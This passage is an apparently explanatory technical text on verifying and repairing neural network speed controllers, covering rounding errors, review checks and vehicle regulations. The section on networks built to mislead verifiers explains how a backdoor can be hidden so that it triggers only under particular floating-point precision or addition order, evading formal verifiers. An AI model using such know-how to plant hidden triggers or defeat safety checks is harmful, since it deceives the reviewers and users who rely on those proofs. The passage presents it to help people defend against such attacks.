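If B starts at or below zero, it can then never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For Controller C, which kept the car's actual speed within 15 m/s, B = v − 15 works with λ = 0.9. At 14 m/s, B is −1, so the next value of B must be at most −0.9. The highest possible next speed is 14.08 m/s, where B is −0.92, which meets this requirement.

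Now suppose that roadworks lower the cap to 10 m/s on one stretch. At 12 m/s on that stretch, B is still negative although the speed is no longer allowed, so the old certificate proves nothing there. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new unsafe region and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they try three repairs in order:

- Keep the controller and recompute only the last layer of the certificate network, using a linear program.
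- Adjust the controller inside the box as well, by gradient steps that reduce the violations left over from the linear program.
- Retrain both the controller and the certificate, but only for the box.

The linear program checks a grid of points and requires a margin at each one. The method assumes a known limit on how fast the vehicle model, controller and certificate can change, so the margin is large enough to cover the states between grid points. A final check covers crossings into and out of the box, so that B can't become positive when the method switches from one certificate to the other.

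Repair can work only if the box is large enough. A car that arrives at the roadworks at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 12.5 m to slow to 10 m/s, so no repair can work if the box begins only 10 m before the roadworks. In the experiments, repair failed on both systems listed when the box's margin was 0.6 times the default. The linear program alone was enough at margins of 0.8 and 1, while repairs with larger margins took longer and sometimes required local retraining.

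Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems, with five new obstacles in each, and it found a repair every time. The repair for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 15.5 minutes. Later repairs were mostly faster because the method could start from the previous one. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded only three times, each time on a problem's first obstacle, and timed out after two hours in the other cases listed. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three successes, where it ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the reward was on average 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

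A comparison of repair with shielding, a kind of run-time filter, covered 200 runs per setting. On one problem with three obstacles, the repairs took 95.7 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573.2 seconds. The repaired controller completed every run safely, and the shielded one completed 97%. If the shield's time was spread evenly over the runs, it exceeded the repair time after about 34 runs on this problem and about 146 on another. Repair therefore suits obstacles that stay in place, and Lv and colleagues recommend shielding for those that soon disappear.

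The method doesn't protect the system while the repair is running. A vehicle that detects an obstacle has to stop or rely on another safeguard until the new proof is ready. The measured times also exclude the time taken to detect the obstacle, and the proof assumes that the detected position is correct.

### Lattice networks

An older approach changes the controller's architecture so that an engineer can see which weights caused a failure. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, use lattice networks, which compute several linear functions of the state, take the smallest value in each of several groups, and output the largest of these. Controller C can be written this way with a single group:

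a = min(2, 14.5 − v).

Each linear piece of the controller now has its own weights, so a repair can start with the piece that was active at the counterexample. Changing only that piece may not be enough. To command 3 m/s² at 13 m/s, an engineer could raise the second function to 16 − v, but the minimum would still be 2 unless the first function also rose.

Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore solve two convex optimisation problems. The first changes the active piece as little as possible to avoid the violation, while limiting its weights so that runs from an already verified set of states stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The second adjusts the other pieces so that the repaired piece determines the output at the counterexample. The conditions are stricter than necessary, so the method may find no repair even when one exists.

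They demonstrated it on a model of a four-wheel car with three state variables. The car moved at a constant 0.3 m/s, and the controller set its yaw rate (how fast it turns). They corrupted 25 of the 1,850 training samples so that the car would steer into a forbidden area. The repair took 8.4 seconds and fixed the one counterexample they tested.

The repaired command is physically implausible. The counterexample lies 1 mm from the forbidden area with the car heading towards it, and the printed weights give a yaw rate there of about −9.9 radians a second, or more than one and a half full turns a second. If the car could turn at no more than 1 radian a second, it would travel another 6 mm towards the area before it was parallel to the edge, so the counterexample would already be in the losing set and the controller would need a correction several steps earlier. The formal problem does not capture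 this because it covers only violations at the next step and puts no limit on the command.

### How far these repairs scale, and what they assume

All these methods have been shown to work only on small systems. ReachECO's three tasks have between two and four state variables. The docking controller has about 690 million cells, and adding two variables at the same resolution would raise the number to 18 trillion. ReachECO examines only the cells that its analysis reaches, but Kresse and colleagues still call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge. Lv and colleagues' grid also grows quickly with the number of variables.

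Small repairs can also leave little room for error in the vehicle model. ReachECO's changes in the cruise control test were concentrated near the edge of the losing set, because the method is designed to keep the original behaviour for as long as possible. In the braking example, the repaired controller first brakes 25 m from the obstacle and stops with 2.5 m to spare. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle. A repair computed for 4 m/s² would have started braking at 40 m.

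## Checking a claimed guarantee before deployment

The proof for the repaired controller in the braking example was valid only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². Before accepting the claim "this controller cannot exceed the limit", a reviewer has to find such assumptions and compare them with the real vehicle. The assumptions concern which quantity is limited, which inputs and length of time the proof covers, the vehicle model, the program that produced the proof, and the exact controller file and hardware in the car.

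### What the limit applies to

The verifier reads the limit from a property file, which determines the quantity the proof covers. If the file constrains the network's output but the claim is about the car's speed, the proof is incomplete without a closed-loop argument like the one for Controller C.

A property written in the wrong units can be meaningless. Suppose a network's output runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 20 m/s, so a cap of 15 m/s is an output of 0.75. If the property file instead requires an output of at most 15, it allows speeds up to 300 m/s, and a verifier can prove it for almost any network.

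Two quick tests expose such mistakes. One is to check the same property on a network that breaks the cap, such as Controller B with its output scaled in the same way. If the verifier reports that the cap holds, the property file is wrong. The other is to have the verifier try to prove an obviously false claim, such as that Controller A never commands more than 5 m/s. If it finds a proof, the input region is probably empty, as it would be for the misprinted glider rule.

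### Which inputs the proof covers

The property file also gives the range of each measurement. A reviewer can compare these ranges with the sensor's data sheet and count how many readings in recorded drives fall outside them. Suppose the sensor's software reports a gap of 500 m whenever it detects no vehicle. On a scale where 50 m is 1, x1 becomes 10, and Controller A commands 86 m/s. Its proof is still correct, because it covers only inputs in the square.

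Clamping each measurement to its verified range extends the proof to every numerical reading, but a missing reading needs a separate rule, such as braking. The reviewer should reject the claim if some readings fall outside the verified region and nothing clamps them.

The proof may also not cover every part of the region. Verifiers often split a region into pieces, and the log should contain a proof for each one. If the verifier ran out of time on a piece, that piece is unproved. Proofs for separate boxes, as with the prosthesis, can also leave gaps between the boxes.

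A reading can also lie inside the region and be wrong. Suppose a camera reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and the controller clips its command to the limit it has read. The clip works as designed, but it allows 22.2 m/s where the legal limit is 8.3 m/s. Assessing this risk requires testing how often the camera misreads signs, and such a test supports only a probabilistic claim. Using the lower of the camera's reading and the limit stored in a map reduces the risk, because the cap is then too high only if both values are too high.

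### How long the guarantee lasts

If the proof covers every input, a cap on the controller's commands holds indefinitely, because the cap applies to each command separately. A proof about a car's speed may cover only a few seconds, and the verifier's settings show how many.

A supplier whose proof covers five seconds might argue that the proof can be reapplied every five seconds. This works only if every state the car can be in after five seconds is also an allowed starting state. The reviewer can check this by comparing the final ranges in the verifier's output with the starting ranges. If any final range extends outside its starting range, the supplier needs an invariant or a longer analysis.

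### Whether the vehicle model fits

The proof for Controller C covers disturbances of at most 0.3 m/s², roughly the effect of a 3% downhill slope. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.59 m/s². Controller C commands an acceleration of 14.5 − v at these speeds, so the car settles at about 15.09 m/s, above the cap.

Added load also lengthens the stopping distance. A braking force that slows a 1,500 kg car at 5 m/s² slows it at only 3.75 m/s² with 500 kg on board. Its stopping distance from 15 m/s grows from 22.5 m to 30 m, so the gap-dependent cap would let it drive too fast.

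The engineer should ask for a list of the model's constants and the measurements behind them. A track test can then check the model. At each update, the engineer subtracts the commanded acceleration from the measured one, and for Controller C the difference must stay between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². On the 6% slope, it would be about 0.59 m/s² from the first update. The tests need to include the steepest road and the heaviest load that the claim covers. The car can run the same check while driving and switch to a fallback when the model no longer fits, provided the fallback can still act in time.

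### What produced the proof

The log should include the verifier's name, version and settings, and the result of every query. Only a "holds" result from a sound verifier supports a hard guarantee. Running a second verifier on the same file can reveal a bug in the first.

Two verifiers can also miss the same error if both ignore rounding. The chip in the car rounds its results, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NNV and CORA among the tools that assume exact real-number arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

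### Whether the car runs the verified file

A hash is a short value computed from every byte of a file. If the hash of the controller in the car differs from the hash in the verifier's log, somebody has changed or converted the file since the proof. Conversion is normal, because cars often run a compiled version of the network. After a conversion, the supplier needs a build record that links the two files and a test that compares their outputs.

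Retraining or compressing a controller after the proof can invalidate the proof. Retraining did so when it turned Controller A into Controller B. A compression tool that stores weights as whole numbers and rounds halves up would change Controller B's repaired weight a from 4.5 back to 5, undoing the repair.

The safest option is to verify the compressed network itself. Another is differential verification, which Murray describes as bounding the difference between a network and its pruned or quantised copy over an input region. If the original never commands more than 14.5 m/s in that region and the copy never differs from it by more than 0.3 m/s, the copy stays below 15 m/s. These methods assume exact arithmetic in both networks, so they do not cover rounding errors on the chip.

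### How rounding can break a proof

Most chips that run neural networks store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits and the 16-bit format has 11. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to a number it can store. Between 8 and 16, the numbers it can store are about a millionth apart in the 32-bit format and 0.0078 apart in the 16-bit format.

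Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right, because 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits and the chip rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting first gives 1. The order of a long sum can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

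Controller A's rounding errors add up to at most 0.0000013 m/s in the 32-bit format and 0.011 m/s in the 16-bit format, both far smaller than the 1 m/s gap between its highest command and the cap.

The error can be much larger if a network adds and then subtracts huge numbers. Take the repaired controller with weights (4.5, 4, 6), whose highest command is exactly 15. Suppose somebody adds 4,000,004 to the input of h1 and subtracts 4.5 times as much, 18,000,018, from c. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, so the cap still holds. At (1, 1), a 32-bit chip has to compute

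4.5 × 4,000,006 = 18,000,027.

At this size the format can store only even numbers, and the chip rounds to 18,000,028. The constant c is now −18,000,012, so the command is 16 m/s. A chip that multiplies and adds in a single operation, rounding only once, would return 15, so the same file produces a command within the cap on one chip and above it on another.

### Networks built to mislead verifiers

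*No Soundness in the Real World* uses this effect to hide backdoors. The paper adds a small detector to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version uses the sum with 16,777,216 to tell whether the chip uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and three others detect the order of addition. When the detector finds its target environment, the network gives wrong answers, and its accuracy is 0.11%, compared with 98.11% in other environments.

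An ordinary change of settings can trigger a backdoor. One of the order-based networks, run on a graphics card, was accurate when it processed ten images at a time but almost always wrong when it processed one at a time.

The paper tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them caught the easiest order-based backdoor, and four caught the intermediate one, which the paper attributes to luck. All of them missed the hardest order-based backdoor and the precision backdoor. None of the eight environments tested triggered the hardest order-based backdoor, so in that case the verifiers missed a possible failure that nobody had observed.

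The paper also proves that other verifiers can have the same problem. Interval bounds that are rounded outwards contain the exact result, but they can miss the result the chip computes if it adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier.

This attack is weak evidence of how often an honestly trained controller will fail, because the detectors need carefully chosen weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The attack matters more when the network comes from a supplier the reviewer doesn't fully trust, because neither a proof nor tests on a different computer would rule out a hidden trigger.

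Murray's experiments used a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and certifies that no small change to an image can change the network's answer. For three honestly trained image classifiers, Murray searched around the certified test images for an image that the 32-bit network would classify differently, and found none at the standard sizes of change. False certificates existed only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter.

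Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the speed example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search showed that at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes to two other networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates. All three networks are classifiers, but a speed controller performs the same kinds of sums.

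### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and to subtract that amount from the available margin. For a speed cap, the corresponding condition would be

U + E ≤ 15,

where U is the proven ceiling in exact arithmetic and E is the largest possible rounding error over the whole input region. Murray computes the error layer by layer. If D_i bounds the error after layer i, then

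D_i = α_i·D_{i−1} + β_i.

The factor α_i bounds how much the layer can enlarge the error it receives, and β_i bounds the error added by the layer's own rounding. The calculation holds for any order of addition and also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

On five of six models, accounting for 32-bit rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, which used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Comparing the 32-bit network with a 64-bit run of the same network raised the share to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs, so a reviewer should be wary if a supplier verifies a network and then converts it to 16 bits.

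The method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. Murray developed the theory with generative AI, but the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. The theory also doesn't cover activations such as tanh, which round their results, or chip-specific operations that combine several steps.

### Practical protection against rounding

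The easiest way to protect against rounding error is to prove a slightly lower cap. If the error cannot exceed 0.011 m/s, proving a cap of 14.98 m/s is enough to guarantee 15 m/s. A margin chosen without an error bound is weaker evidence, because the altered controller above was wrong by 1 m/s.

For a fixed cap, a final clip in simple code is better still. Comparing a command with 15 and choosing the smaller number involves no rounding, so the clip stops the 16 m/s command whatever caused it. Three details need checking:

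- An overflow in the network can produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"). The rule "if v is greater than 15, use 15" lets NaN through, because every such comparison with it is false. The rule "if v is at most 15, use v; otherwise brake" does not.
- A cap of 50 km/h is 13.888… m/s, which the chip cannot store exactly, so the engineer should round the stored cap down.
- No later step, such as a conversion of units or a smoothing filter, may raise the command again.

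When clipping the output cannot enforce a rule, engineers can fix the order of every operation and use a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* says bound propagation would then be sound for the deployed network. It also mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

In every case, the reviewer should run the final build on the real hardware, with the batch size and settings the car will use, and compare its commands with a 64-bit reference. A difference larger than E shows that the analysis doesn't describe the hardware, but differences within E on the test inputs don't prove that it does.

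### What standards and regulations expect

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in AI components. ISO's summary describes properties that can support a "convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". The summary does not mention formal proof, and it states that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The contents list of an August 2024 draft includes safety requirements, metrics and thresholds, architectural measures and data. ISO now lists the document as due for revision.

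In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force everywhere. The Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notification to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to the same article, so a speed limiter in a car with a human driver would fall outside them.

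Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session report indexed by GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

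A proof of an output limit could support one claim in such a case, with its input region and vehicle model listed as assumptions. Track tests and monitoring would have to support those assumptions. A June proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would similarly require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026.

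### Matching the method to the limit

The table gives the least demanding method that is usually adequate for each type of limit. Each method also requires a check that the car runs the file and settings the engineers examined.

| Type of limit | Cheapest adequate method | Check that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on the command | Final clip | Test the clip in the final build, including NaN, and confirm that nothing after it raises the command |
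| Cap that depends on the gap or a speed sign | Clip to a formula | Measure sensor errors, braking and delays against the formula's assumptions |
| Limit on the change between successive commands | Store the last command and clip the next one | Test start-up, and decide which rule wins if this one conflicts with another |
| Several linear limits at once | Output layer that computes a permitted point | Prove that a permitted command exists for every input, and allow for rounding |
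| Limit with a curved, convex boundary | Projection onto a slightly smaller set | Bound the error that remains when the iterations stop |
| Rule that compares outputs at different inputs | Penalty or certified training, with repair if needed | Verify the final network over the whole region, including rounding, and recheck older properties after any repair |
| Actual speed, for a trip of any length | Proven rule for safe commands, enforced by an output layer | Compare the vehicle model with track tests on slopes and under load |
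| Actual speed or position, for a few seconds | Reachability analysis of the finished controller | Confirm the starting states, time covered, update rate and vehicle model |
| Limit on an average | Training with a Lagrange multiplier | Test the final controller on fresh runs and report the uncertainty |
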